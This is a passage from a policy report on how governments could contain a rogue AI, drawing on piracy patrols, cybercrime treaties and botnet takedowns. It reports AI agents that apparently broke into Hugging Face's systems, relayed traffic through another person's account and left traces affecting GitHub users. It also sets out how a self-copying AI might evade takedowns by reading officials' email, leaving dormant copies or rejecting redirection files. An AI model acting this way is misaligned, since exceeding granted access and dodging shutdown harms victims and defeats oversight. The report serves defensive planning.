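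Governments would then need a text quickly. In 2001 they could copy from a treaty on terrorist financing that only four states had joined. A treaty on rogue AI would be worth drafting now, even if very few governments ratified it, because governments could copy from it later.

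## The naval coalition against Somali piracy, 2008 to 2012

The Security Council can also permit governments to act without ordering them to, as it did in 2008 when it let foreign navies pursue pirates into Somalia's waters and onto its land. Warships from rival powers then spent years protecting the same shipping lanes without a common commander. Reported attacks fell from 237 in 2011 to 15 in 2013 but have risen again since late 2023.

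### A business that needed a coast

Somali pirates usually wanted a ransom rather than the cargo. They attacked in skiffs, small, fast boats often launched from a larger mother ship. Once aboard, they rounded up the crew, took the ship to a port under pirate control and held it there until negotiations ended, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Piracy in the Horn of Africa*.

Negotiations could last for months, so the pirates paid local people for a safe anchorage, guards, food and khat, a stimulant leaf that the guards chewed. The World Bank's *The Pirates of Somalia* (2013) describes how the Islamist insurgents of al-Shabaab charged a "development" fee for using their coast. In Puntland, a self-governing region in the north-east, pirates bribed officials not to interfere.

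The World Bank counted 149 hijacked ships and 3,741 captured crew members from 2005 onwards, and estimated total ransoms at $315 million to $385 million. One Earth Future, an American foundation, estimated that pirates collected $238 million in 2010 alone, according to The Week's *A record-breaking year for pirates*. The foundation put the average ransom that year at $5.4 million, up from $150,000 in 2005. Shipowners rarely disclosed what they paid, and the two totals are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that pirates collected more than 60 per cent of all the ransoms in 2010.

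One Earth Future put the wider costs of piracy at $7 billion to $12 billion for 2010, including naval patrols and longer routes. The World Bank estimated from trade figures that piracy cost the world economy about $18 billion a year, give or take $6 billion. Even the lowest of these figures is almost 30 times the ransoms paid in 2010, which helps explain why so many governments were willing to send warships.

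### Somalia's consent and three resolutions

Foreign navies may seize pirates only on the high seas, so they could not legally pursue them into Somalia's territorial sea. Somalia's Transitional Federal Government could not catch them either, because it controlled little of the country. It asked for help, and on 2 June 2008 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1816, which allowed states cooperating with the Somali government to enter its waters for six months and use "all necessary means" against pirates there. In December, Resolution 1846 extended this permission for another 12 months, again with Somalia's consent (United Nations, *Security Council Decides States, Regional Organizations May Use 'All Necessary Means'*, 2008).

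Two weeks later, after a letter from Somalia's president, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1851 (2008)* extended the permission to operations on land. Only states that Somalia had named in advance to the Secretary-General could use it, and they had to respect human rights and the laws of war. The Council also specified that the permission applied only to Somalia and did not create customary law. Coastal states such as Indonesia did not want foreign navies to claim a similar right in their waters.

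Somalia's consent would probably have given foreign navies enough legal authority to act without the UN Security Council. But it came from a government that many Somalis did not recognise, and the Council's resolutions removed any doubt about whether the navies could rely on it.

Navies rarely used the permission to act on land. The EU's force first acted on shore in May 2012, when aircraft destroyed equipment that pirates had gathered for an attack, according to OCCRP's *Behind the Demise of Somali Pirates*.

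### Navies without a common commander

Three multinational forces patrolled off Somalia. The EU launched Operation Atalanta in December 2008, mainly to protect ships carrying food aid. The Combined Maritime Forces, a US-led coalition based in Bahrain, set up Combined Task Force 151 in January 2009 to deal with pirates. NATO's Operation Ocean Shield followed that August. China, India and Russia also sent warships, which stayed under national command. The deployment was China's first such mission so far from home in modern times.

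These forces followed different rules and answered to different authorities, and some of their governments regarded one another as potential enemies, so they divided the work instead of combining their fleets. In February 2009 they began directing merchant ships through a shared corridor in the Gulf of Aden, nearly 500 nautical miles long, with separate lanes for eastbound and westbound traffic. Warships from the multinational forces each patrolled a section of the corridor. Merchant ships entered at times set by their speed, so that slow and fast ships passed through the most dangerous stretch together at night, when pirates seldom attacked. Chinese, Indian and Russian warships mostly escorted convoys, which foreign merchant ships could join.

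Naval officers settled the details at regular meetings in Bahrain called SHADE, short for Shared Awareness and Deconfliction. Deconfliction meant keeping forces from getting in each other's way or leaving gaps. Nobody at SHADE could give another navy orders. Between meetings, ships used Mercury, a text-chat system that the EU ran over the internet. It carried no classified information, so a Chinese officer could report a suspicious skiff to a European one without either government sharing intelligence. Even so, China, India and Japan only began coordinating their convoy timetables in January 2012. Before then, two convoys might leave on the same day and none on the next.

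Diplomats had a separate forum, the Contact Group on Piracy off the Coast of Somalia, which first met in January 2009. It had no treaty and could not bind anyone. Its working groups dealt with naval coordination, law, shipping and, later, the pirates' money. According to The Conversation's *Somali piracy, once an unsolvable security threat, has almost completely stopped*, the United States handpicked their leaders so that every government and company whose help was needed would take part.

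### Razor wire, locked rooms and armed guards

The navies could not watch the whole area. By 2011 pirates were attacking more than 1,000 nautical miles from Somalia. They could board a ship within minutes of being spotted, so merchant crews had to be able to hold them off until help arrived.

About fifteen industry and government bodies wrote "best management practices" for merchant ships. They advised captains to register their voyages with the naval forces, keep a good lookout, travel at full speed through dangerous waters and surround the deck with razor wire. Many ships also had a citadel, a reinforced room where the crew could lock themselves in and call for help. Pirates who could not reach the crew had no hostages and often could not sail the ship. Naval commandos could also storm the ship with less risk. By 2022, nearly 90 per cent of merchant ships in the Gulf of Aden were registering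 voluntarily, according to an EU statement republished by Dryad Global.

Many shipowners also hired armed guards, which the industry had long resisted for fear of making attacks more violent. The Small Arms Survey (2012) estimated that about a quarter of ships carried guards, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fighting Maritime Piracy* put the share at 40 per cent of large commercial vessels and the price of a four-man team at $45,000. Pirates had not hijacked any ship with armed guards aboard.

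Guards sometimes shot people who were not pirates. In February 2012 two Italian marines protecting the tanker *Enrica Lexie* killed two Indian fishermen, apparently mistaking them for pirates. India and Italy argued over who could try the marines until 2021, when India's Supreme Court closed the case after Italy paid compensation.

### Trials in Kenya, Seychelles and Mauritius

Any state could try the pirates under universal jurisdiction, but most of the governments whose navies caught them did not want to. A trial in Europe meant flying in suspects and witnesses, and officials feared that the defendants would claim asylum afterwards. The EU instead made agreements to hand suspects over to Kenya, Seychelles and Mauritius, and donors paid for courtrooms, prosecutors' training and prisons. Some convicts later served their sentences in new prisons in Somalia.

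Kenya took most of the early cases, then gave notice in 2010 that it would end its agreement because other countries were not sharing the burden. It continued to accept suspects case by case. The Security Council had also suggested that foreign warships carry police officers from the region, known as "shipriders", to make arrests and gather evidence, but navies made little use of them.

By May 2026 the EU force had transferred 177 suspects, and courts had convicted 145 of them, according to EUNAVFOR's *Key Facts and Figures* (2026). Garrod counted about seven times as many suspects tried in all countries over ten years.

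Jack Lang, a former French minister who advised the UN Secretary-General on piracy, reported in January 2011 that more than 90 per cent of captured pirates had been released without trial. Often a warship's crew had found a skiff with fuel and ladders but had not seen an attack, or the suspects had thrown their weapons overboard. The coalition had no common command and no common standard for treating prisoners. In May 2010 Russian marines freed the tanker *Moscow University*, captured ten pirates and set them adrift in a small boat far from land. A Russian official later said that they had probably died.

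### Why attacks fell

The International Maritime Bureau (IMB), a branch of the International Chamber of Commerce, has the longest series of figures on attacks. The EU force's figures are lower, mostly because they leave out many attacks on dhows (traditional wooden boats) and other small vessels.

| Year | Attacks (IMB) | Hijackings (IMB) | Share that succeeded | Attacks (EU) | Hijackings (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
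| 2008 | 111 | 42 | 38% | – | – |
| 2009 | 217 | 47 | 22% | 163 | 46 |
| 2010 | 219 | 49 | 22% | 174 | 47 |
| 2011 | 237 | 28 | 12% | 176 | 25 |
| 2012 | 75 | 14 | 19% | 34 | 5 |
| 2013 | 15 | 2 | 13% | 4 | 0 |

The IMB figures come from ICC's *2009 Worldwide piracy figures surpass 400*, *Piracy attacks in East and West Africa dominate world report*, *Piracy falls in 2012* (2013) and *Somali pirate clampdown caused drop in global piracy, IMB report reveals* (2014). Most of the EU figures are in Bruxelles2's *0 boat hacked off Somalia in 2013. Hope it lasts!*, published before 2013 ended. A later EUNAVFOR factsheet (2014) raised the number of attacks in 2013 to seven.

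Patrols alone did not stop the pirates. In 2009, the first full year of large-scale patrols, a smaller share of attacks succeeded, but the number of attacks almost doubled. In 2010, attacks in the Gulf of Aden fell from 117 to 53, according to ICC's *Hostage-taking at sea rises to record levels, says IMB*, but the total number of attacks by Somali pirates stayed about the same because the pirates had moved elsewhere. Shortland and Vothknecht (2010), in *Combating "Maritime Terrorism" off the Coast of Somalia*, found that the patrols had stabilised attacks at a high level and pushed them from the protected corridor to the open sea.

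The pirates' success rate fell before the number of attacks dropped sharply. ICC's *As world piracy hits a new high, more ships are escaping* reported that pirates hijacked 24 ships in the first nine months of 2011, compared with 35 in the same months of 2010, and that their success rate fell from 28 to 12 per cent. These figures imply that the number of attempts rose by about 60 per cent.

This order of events suggests that the turning point came at sea. If Somali elders or police had driven the pirates from the coast, fewer skiffs would have set out, but those that did would have had about the same chance of success. Guards who fired warning shots at a skiff might have reported an attack that an unguarded crew would never have noticed, which would make the success rate look lower than it was. But better reporting cannot explain why the number of hijackings also fell.

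Guards probably made a large difference. If they had no effect and only one merchant ship in ten carried them in 2011 and 2012, the chance that all 30 ships in the EU's count of hijackings for those years would be unguarded is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If one ship in four carried guards, the chance is about 0.02 per cent. This does not prove that the guards themselves made the difference, since owners who paid for them may also have had faster ships and better-trained crews. Some pirates also chose another target instead. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Captain Phillips strikes back*, Conrad Thorpe, a security executive, said that a guarded ship was not worth the pirates' bother if they could "go and find someone else without". Unguarded ships became harder to find as more ships hired guards.

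It is impossible to separate the guards' contribution from the navies' in the data, because naval tactics changed at the same time. During 2011, warships targeted the captured vessels that pirates were using as mother ships. In one operation the Indian navy captured 61 pirates, according to ICC's *Attacks off the Somali coast drive piracy to record high, reports IMB*. Sorenson and Widen (2014), in *Irregular Warfare and Tactical Changes*, concluded that pirates changed their tactics, navies got better at capturing them and merchant ships got better at avoiding them.

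Events on shore probably helped keep attacks low later. Bueger, a political scientist who studies security at sea, lists declining support from local communities among the causes, and ISS Africa, a research institute, reports that communities and local police closed the pirates' bases on shore. The Conversation's account gives this less weight because conditions in Somalia as a whole did not improve much. Both views could be right, since pirates needed a few protected anchorages, and losing those could hurt them even if the rest of the country stayed poor and violent.

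### The return of the pirates

The World Bank warned in 2013 that patrols and guards would work only while they remained in place and might cost too much to keep up. One Earth Future put the cost of naval operations in 2011 at about $1.3 billion. NATO ended its mission in December 2016, and piracy stayed rare for several more years. The UN authorisation lapsed in March 2022, when Somalia no longer wanted it renewed. Foreign navies could still seize pirates on the high seas, but needed Somalia's permission to follow them to the coast. In January 2023 the shipping industry stopped classifying the Indian Ocean as a high-risk area for piracy.

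Somali pirates began seizing large ships again in December 2023, soon after Houthi attacks from Yemen on ships in the Red Sea had drawn warships there. The IMB recorded eight incidents in 2024 and five in 2025, according to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). In its January 2026 annual report, the IMB still described the Somali threat as "contained by naval presence", according to ICC's *Global maritime piracy and armed robbery increased in 2025* (2026). The war with Iran began the next month, and by August two regional conflicts were stretching navies thin, according to gCaptain's *Piracy Observer Says Somali Incidents Rising as Navies Stretched* (2026).

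Somali pirates attacked 15 ships and hijacked eight from January to September 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *Maritime Piracy in 2026 Fell to 1992 Levels Despite Somalia-Yemen Surge* (2026). Attacks are still far below their peak, but more than half succeeded, compared with about one in eight in 2011. The numbers are small, and the pirates seem to have picked easy targets. Two of the ships they took in the spring had sailed unusually close to the coast without armed guards, according to ISS Africa.

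Getting the ships back has been slow and sometimes deadly. EUNAVFOR's *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia* describes two raids by Puntland's maritime police in September. In the first, the police freed the tanker *Sibu 1* with its whole crew safe and arrested up to 21 suspects. Four days later they stormed the *Honour 25*, which pirates had held since April, and five of its crew died. At the end of November, pirates still held a third tanker, the *Asana*, which they had seized more than four months earlier.

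*Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (Schuler, 2026) reports that six pirates boarded the container ship *Marsa Virgo* in the Gulf of Aden on 28 November. The crew retreated to the citadel, and the pirates left for reasons authorities have not disclosed.

The return of piracy supports the World Bank's warning, although the coalition first gave shipping about a decade of relative safety. The return does not show whether navies or guards mattered more, because warships had gone elsewhere and shipowners had probably relaxed their precautions too.

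### Would rivals patrol together against a rogue AI?

Rival navies cooperated off Somalia partly because pirates threatened all of them. The pirates attacked ships from all five permanent members of the Security Council and took captives of 125 nationalities, according to the World Bank's *Pirates of Somalia*. Rogue AI has not yet created such a broad shared interest. The best-documented incidents of 2026 involved American companies' models, and the known victims were mostly in the United States and Australia. Chinese officials could reasonably see these incidents as America's problem. An AI that broke into computers indiscriminately would soon give every major power a reason to act.

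But attacks did not fall until more than three years after Resolution 1816. An AI that copied itself could spread around the world before diplomats held their first meeting. Governments would need the equivalent of SHADE and Mercury in place beforehand, with named officials who already knew each other and had practised working together.

The pirates also had no state behind them, and China did not suspect the US Navy when a Somali skiff attacked a Chinese ship. A rogue AI has no state behind it by definition, but other governments might mistake its actions for espionage. Governments might also want to keep the copies of the AI they captured. A copy of an advanced AI could be worth billions of dollars, whereas a pirate's skiff was worth almost nothing to a navy. Coalition members might suspect each other of studying captured copies instead of deleting them.

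The navies could divide their work by area or by convoy, and each contribution was useful by itself. A Chinese escort protected its convoy even if a Russian warship failed to arrive. Governments can divide the work of protecting computers from a rogue AI in the same way, with each warning its own companies and helping them repair their systems. Removing the AI, however, is a weakest-link problem. If 30 countries delete every copy on their territory and one does not, the AI can spread again from that country.

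Somalia's consent would be the hardest condition to reproduce in a response to rogue AI. Its government invited foreign forces because it could not police its own coast. The United States and China can police their own data centres, and neither is likely to invite the other in. A smaller country whose technicians were overwhelmed might invite foreign help. It could copy the safeguards in Resolution 1851 by naming the states that may help, setting an end date and declaring that the permission creates no precedent. Its consent would make the help lawful, so it would not need to wait for the Security Council.

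Mercury would be a good model for exchanging the internet addresses of infected machines. However, an AI skilled at hacking might be able to read the messages, which pirates in skiffs could not do, so the participants would need to agree on a second way to communicate.

### Protecting ships and protecting computers

Shipowners made hijacking harder without knowing who would attack or when. Companies can do the same against a rogue AI.

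| On a ship | In a computer network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Razor wire, speed and a good lookout | Prompt repair of known flaws, strong login checks and monitoring | An AI can try many more targets, and try each one repeatedly |
| Citadel | Offline backups and a way to work without the network | Backups do not stop the AI from stealing data |
| Registering the voyage with naval forces | Giving a national response team an emergency contact | The team usually cannot come aboard and remove the intruder |
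| Armed guards | Staff or software that can cut off an intruder at once | Striking back could damage an innocent owner's computer |

A pirate attack used up fuel and several days at sea, and the pirates risked drowning or arrest. When seven out of eight attacks failed, many crews seem to have given up. An AI would lose far less from a failed attempt. If it tries to break into 10,000 companies, and better security cuts its chance of success at each one from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, it will still get into about ten. Security that would have ruined a pirate gang may only slow an AI down, though the delay gives defenders more time to find it.

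Securing computers may protect others more than razor wire on ships did. A well-protected ship could send pirates towards a less protected one, but securing a computer also denies the AI a place from which to attack others. OpenAI's agents used somebody else's account in this way when they relayed traffic through it. The closest parallel at sea is the mother ship, a vessel that pirates use as a base. Pirates still hijack dhows for this purpose, and have reached as far as 600 nautical miles from Somalia's east coast, according to MSCIO's *Weekly Report* (2026), a bulletin from the EU force's maritime security centre. Many dhow owners could never have afforded a $45,000 guard team, although a captured dhow endangered the ships of much richer companies.

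Small businesses, schools and clinics are in a similar position. They often run old software and have little money for security, and an intruder can use their machines to attack larger targets. Governments and large technology companies would therefore have good reason to help pay to protect them, even if these organisations held nothing a rogue AI wanted.

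## Dismantling criminal computer networks across borders

Criminals already launch attacks from other people's badly protected computers. A botnet is a network of infected computers controlled remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Police and companies fight botnets with takedowns, coordinated operations that seize or disable the computers, domains and accounts on which a criminal network runs. The infected machines may be in a hundred countries, so investigators need a legal way to get evidence and help from abroad.

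### The Budapest Convention

The oldest treaty for this purpose is the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in November 2001. Countries outside Europe can join, and the treaty had 82 parties in June 2026, according to the Cybercrime Convention Committee's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The United States is a party, but Russia and China are not. South Korea, whose police needed foreign records after the bank attacks, had been invited to join but had not yet done so that June.

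Members must make the same basic acts a crime, including breaking into a computer, intercepting data and disrupting a system. They must also give their police powers suited to electronic evidence. By the end of 2025, only 54 per cent of the world's states had specific powers of this kind broadly in place, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

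Electronic evidence can disappear before a foreign court has considered a request for it, so the convention makes preserving data and handing it over separate steps. Police can ask another member to make a company preserve particular records for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request. Every member also runs a 24-hour contact point, much like the focal points for disease outbreaks, whose staff can arrange preservation, give technical advice and help locate suspects.

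Every offence in the convention requires intent, and the convention obliges its members to help one another only with criminal cases. Police could therefore use it while they suspected a human intruder, as they might have after the Hugging Face break-in. If the developer then showed that nobody had meant its AI to attack, the case might no longer involve a crime. The police could then lose access to foreign records, even though they now knew whose records they needed.

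### Formal requests and the second protocol

Police normally obtain the preserved records through mutual legal assistance, a formal request from one government to another. A prosecutor drafts the request, and the justice ministry checks it, has it translated and sends it to its foreign counterpart. A court there orders the company to produce the records, which return by the same route. The convention's members concluded in 2014 that an answer normally took six months to two years, and that police abandoned many requests. A group President Obama appointed to review US surveillance estimated in 2013 that the United States took about ten months on average to respond.

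These estimates are more than a decade old, but the problem remains. According to the Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention*, very little reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or court decision, because police powers are limited by territory.

The second protocol, which opened for signature in May 2022, would let police ask a foreign company directly for a customer's identity, or ask a foreign domain registrar to identify who registered a web address. It also provides for joint investigation teams and for faster help in emergencies, which it defines as situations involving a significant and imminent risk to someone's life or safety. An AI that disabled a hospital would qualify, but the Medicare breach would not.

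| Treaty | Opened for signature | Support | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention | November 2001 | 82 parties | Since 2004 |
| Its second protocol | May 2022 | 52 signatures, 4 ratifications | No, needs 5 ratifications |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | October 2025 | 96 signatures, 3 ratifications | No, needs 40 ratifications |

### The UN convention and its critics

Russia objected to a provision of the Budapest Convention that lets police open data stored in another member state with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, and pressed for a UN treaty instead. The General Assembly adopted one in December 2024, and 72 states signed it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025. The treaty had 96 signatories by 4 December 2026, including Britain, Canada and Australia but not the United States (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). Only Qatar,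 Azerbaijan and Vietnam have ratified it. Vietnam says it will apply the treaty under its own constitutional principles and on the basis of reciprocity (Dutch Treaty Database, *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*).

The UN convention also has common offences, rules on electronic evidence and a round-the-clock contact network. The main human rights objection is that governments can use it to request electronic evidence about any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if the crime had nothing to do with computers. In some countries, that includes criticising the government. Tennant reports fears that authoritarian regimes could use the treaty as a weapon.

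Under the treaty, a government may refuse a request if it has substantial grounds to believe that the purpose is to punish somebody for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. This should protect a dissident whose emails are stored in a country with independent courts, but it does little if they are stored in another dictatorship, because the treaty largely leaves safeguards to each country's own law.

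Russia wanted the UN Cybercrime Convention to cover "extremism", "subversion" and "discrediting the authorities", according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*. Russia failed, but governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol, and a UN meeting in January 2027 will consider whether to negotiate one. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes a Russian draft that would cover extremism and the criminal use of AI. China wants to outlaw intentionally spreading false information with AI. Britain, Norway, New Zealand and the EU want evidence of a gap in existing law before adding any offences.

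Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is technologically neutral, so it can already apply to crimes that people commit with AI. This is a good reason to be sceptical of the Russian and Chinese proposals. Those proposals also target people who misuse AI, so they would not help police investigate an AI that acted without anyone's direction.

### Conficker

Treaties played little part in the campaign against Conficker, one of the largest against a botnet. Conficker was a self-spreading program that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008 through a flaw Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. About 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009, and the program reached the British, French and German armed forces. These details come from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security.

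Every day, each computer infected with Conficker used a formula to generate 250 web addresses and tried to contact them for instructions. Conficker's author could send instructions by registering just one of these addresses. Researchers worked out the formula, so they could list future addresses and register them first. Infected computers then contacted the researchers' servers, known as sinkholes, which recorded the contact but sent no instructions.

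Similar efforts had failed for lack of money. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye kept the Srizbi botnet from its operators in this way for about two weeks, but the criminals regained control when the firm could not afford to continue. This time ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet addresses, waived its registration fees. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the companies that manage addresses with endings such as .com and .org formed the Conficker Working Group. Many members worked on Conficker at night and at weekends. Police officers from several countries followed the group's mailing lists, but their agencies did not formally contribute.

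The group announced itself on 12 February 2009. Four days later, a new version of Conficker appeared that could be updated without contacting a web address. Another version, Conficker C, was programmed to generate 50,000 addresses a day from 1 April, under the national domains of more than 100 countries, and each infected computer would try 500 of them.

The change made small mistakes by the defenders much more harmful. If they miss one address in a thousand, a list of 250 addresses a day leaves at least one open on about 22 per cent of days (1 − 0.999²⁵⁰), while a list of 50,000 leaves about 50 open every day. The malware's author could register all 50 and reach about 39 per cent of the infected computers that day (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

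The group had less than three weeks to get help from registries in more than 100 countries. Most registries cooperated, but some wanted a court order before blocking an address that somebody already owned, and a few said that their national rules forbade the request. China's authorities quickly agreed to block addresses ending in .cn. They kept the resulting data in China, however, and attempts to share data with the United States caused friction. The group took a few legitimate websites offline by mistake and restored them when the owners complained.

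The defenders missed one address on 10 March and another on 17 March, which allowed more computers to upgrade to Conficker C. In April Conficker's author, who has never been publicly identified, used the Conficker C machines to install a fake antivirus program. Close to a million people paid for it, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). But the defenders kept the author from regaining control of most of the botnet.

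Removing Conficker from people's computers went much worse. A year after its release, between five and thirteen million machines still carried one of the first two versions. Asghari and colleagues found nearly a million infections six years after the group had cut the botnet off, even though its makers had long abandoned it. They compared 62 countries and found no visible benefit from national centres that helped people clean their computers. Other differences between the countries, such as the use of unlicensed software, explained much more.

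That result may understate what such centres could do in an emergency. Internet providers had little reason to bother customers about a botnet that nobody controlled, and Germany's centre opened after much of the country's Conficker response was over. But the infections seemed to disappear more slowly than people replaced their Windows XP computers, so governments cannot count on owners to remove them without help.

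### How police took over Emotet

The January 2021 operation against Emotet shows how police and courts carry out a takedown. Emotet spread through infected Word documents attached to emails, and its operators sold access to the infected computers to other gangs. The malware disabled one North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

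Investigators first had to map the network. Emotet ran on several hundred servers around the world. Some managed the infected computers, while others spread the malware or served other criminals. Police gained access to some of these servers and found the internet addresses of about 1.6 million computers that had apparently been infected since April 2020. Investigators had to find nearly all the servers before anybody acted, because the operators could use any that were missed to rebuild the network.

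Each server was subject to the law of the country where it stood, so prosecutors needed legal authority in several countries at once. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, helped to coordinate them, and Europol helped to coordinate the police. Courts can often authorise such seizures before anyone knows who the criminals are. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 unnamed people and obtained a US court order that cut off 277 internet addresses used by the Waledac botnet. Since 2016 US judges have also been able to issue a single warrant covering infected computers in many parts of the country.

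The countries then acted together so that the operators could not move the network from one country to another. Eurojust and Europol's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021) lists authorities from eight countries, including the United States, Germany and Ukraine. The authorities took control of the botnet's servers and used them against it.

Police outside the United States replaced the Emotet malware on servers in their countries with their own file. Infected computers downloaded this file during Emotet's next scheduled update and began contacting police servers instead of the criminals'. On 25 April, a module from the German police uninstalled Emotet, according to HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*.

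This was an ingenious way around the limits on enforcing the law abroad. The police changed files only on servers within their reach, knowing that computers elsewhere would download the result. Asking permission from every country with an infected computer would have been impractical. The U.S. Department of Justice stressed that the operation had touched only what the criminals had installed, not the owners' own information. That makes the intrusion easier to defend, but the other countries' consent may still have been necessary.

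Finally, investigators had to warn the victims. The FBI contacted more than 20 American hosting companies and the authorities in more than 50 countries, and national computer emergency teams passed on further warnings. Dutch police set up a website where people could check whether Emotet had stolen their email details. Owners still had to remove any other malware that Emotet had brought in, because the police file did not remove it.

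### Emotet's return

Duncan (2021), in *Emotet Returns*, reported new Emotet emails on 15 November 2021, less than ten months after the takedown. The operators had set up new control servers and were rebuilding through computers already infected with TrickBot, another botnet. According to Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point, companies had disabled 94 per cent of TrickBot's core servers in October 2020, but the botnet gained more than 140,000 new victims in the following 11 months. The incomplete takedown of TrickBot had therefore helped to undo the more thorough takedown of Emotet.

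Police arrested two people in the Emotet case, which was evidently not enough to stop the group. At the time of the takedown, John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, told Lyngaas of CyberScoop that success often depends more on detaining the main people than on seizing their equipment.

The takedown had a lasting effect. Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, counted about 130,000 computers in the new botnet by March 2022. The earlier figure of 1.6 million covered a longer period, so the two are not strictly comparable, but the difference is large.

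Later operations have also had mixed results. In June 2026, the multinational campaign Operation Endgame hit StealC, a program that steals passwords, and two other malware networks. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes StealC as part of a market in which criminals rent malware to one another. Investigators and Microsoft used AI to help disable more than 200 servers, according to *Wie Ermittler mithilfe von KI 200 Server von Cyberkriminellen lahmlegen konnten* (Schurter, 2026).

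In November nine countries had to act against StealC again. This second operation, which also targeted two other networks, uncovered 6.4 million stolen credentials, according to Otto (2026), in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*. Zorz (2026), in *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins*, reported 235 seized servers. Repeated takedowns can still be worthwhile because they cost criminals money and let victims change their passwords, but they have to continue for as long as somebody keeps rebuilding the networks.

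### A botnet without a central server

The United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania disrupted the Sality botnet on 31 August 2026. It had no central server to seize because its infected computers passed instructions directly to one another. At its peak, it gave its operator access to as many as a million machines, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). It had survived for 23 years, Kitson (2026) reported in *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet*.

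US agencies seized the Sality botnet's American web addresses, and the security company CrowdStrike helped cut off the infected computers. In this kind of network, each computer keeps a list of others to contact. Defenders usually try to fill those lists with their own machines so that the infected computers can contact no others. It is too early to know whether Sality will recover. Mozi, a similar botnet of mostly home routers and cameras, still had many active devices almost two years after somebody used its own update system to shut it down.

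### Why botnets are the closest precedent

Unlike operations against pirates and terrorists, a takedown targets software. The software usually runs on computers whose owners have done nothing wrong, as a rogue AI's copies might. Investigators can disable it without proving who wrote it or what that person intended, and the Conficker group did so without ever learning the author's name. Arrests matter when people could rebuild the network, but a surviving copy of a rogue AI might rebuild it without them, so [removing every copy](#) would matter more than arresting anyone.

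Private companies also control most of what is needed to dismantle these networks. Governments did not control the addresses that Conficker used or the software it infected. In July 2026 the FBI worked with Google to take down NetNut, a network that relayed criminals' traffic through other people's devices (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). Against a rogue AI, cloud companies and AI developers would have to do what registries did against Conficker. They could close an account within minutes, before a legal request to another country had been translated.

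They would need to prepare first. ICANN had never tried to reach every national registry in an emergency, so it improvised with whatever contacts it could find. Afterwards it began collecting a security contact for each one. The Rendon Group and the volunteers also recommended paying two or three people to keep such a group organised. A similar group for AI would cost little compared with the companies' other spending. It could also agree beforehand on how to correct mistakes, which would matter more if the group might cut off a hospital instead of a website.

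### An opponent that can plan

Each stage of the Emotet operation depended on the botnet behaving predictably.

| Stage | Why it worked against Emotet | How a rogue AI might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the network | Infected computers reported to servers that police could enter | Copies might work alone, or contact one another only rarely |
| Obtaining court orders | Police could prepare without alerting the operators | The AI might read an official's email and learn the date |
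| Seizing servers together | The network stayed in place until the police acted | The AI might keep moving, or leave dormant copies behind |
| Redirecting computers | They installed whatever arrived in a scheduled update | The AI might inspect the file and reject it |
| Warning victims | A disconnected computer could wait for its owner to clean it | The AI might break in again through the same flaw |

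Conficker's author responded to the defenders, and some of the volunteers worried that the author was reading their mailing list. But the infected computers could only follow the code they had been given. Conficker C's code contained both the formula for generating addresses and the date it would start using them, so researchers who took it apart in early March knew which addresses the infected computers would try from 1 April. A rogue AI could wait to choose its next address until it needed one, leaving no list of future addresses for defenders to find. It could also change its plan within minutes of noticing a takedown, whereas Conficker's author needed days or weeks.

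A rogue AI might still depend on something like a control server. If it needed specialised chips, it would have to run in a data centre, and could probably use hijacked home computers only to relay traffic or store files. Investigators who traced the traffic back to the data centre could shut down the whole network from there. This would not work against a model small enough to run on the hijacked computers.

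## Removing an AI that runs in many countries

Suppose an American developer's model has copied itself out of the company's computers and is running in rented data centres in Ireland, Singapore and Brazil. Removing it would be much like taking down a botnet, and no single government could order all the necessary steps.

| Task | Who can carry it out | Who can compel them |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the event | The developer, victims and cloud providers, who hold the logs | The government of each one's home country |
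| Secure the developer's copy | The developer | The United States |
| Find and stop other copies | Cloud providers and data-centre owners | Ireland, Singapore and Brazil, and sometimes the provider's home state |
| Cut off accounts and payments | Email and software companies, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Regulators and courts wherever those companies operate |
| Restore affected systems | The systems' owners, with help from national response teams | Usually nobody |
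| Decide that it is over | Nobody has this job | Nobody |

Confirming the event could take days. OpenAI apparently took about a week to learn that its agents had entered Hugging Face's systems, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). Once the developer has confirmed the event, it should take the model offline but keep a sealed copy, because investigators will need it to recognise other copies.

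Something like the later steps has already happened on a very small scale, involving one institute and one company. After an AI agent's activity affected users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, Britain's AI Security Institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, suspend the account and notify the users, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

### Who can order a shutdown

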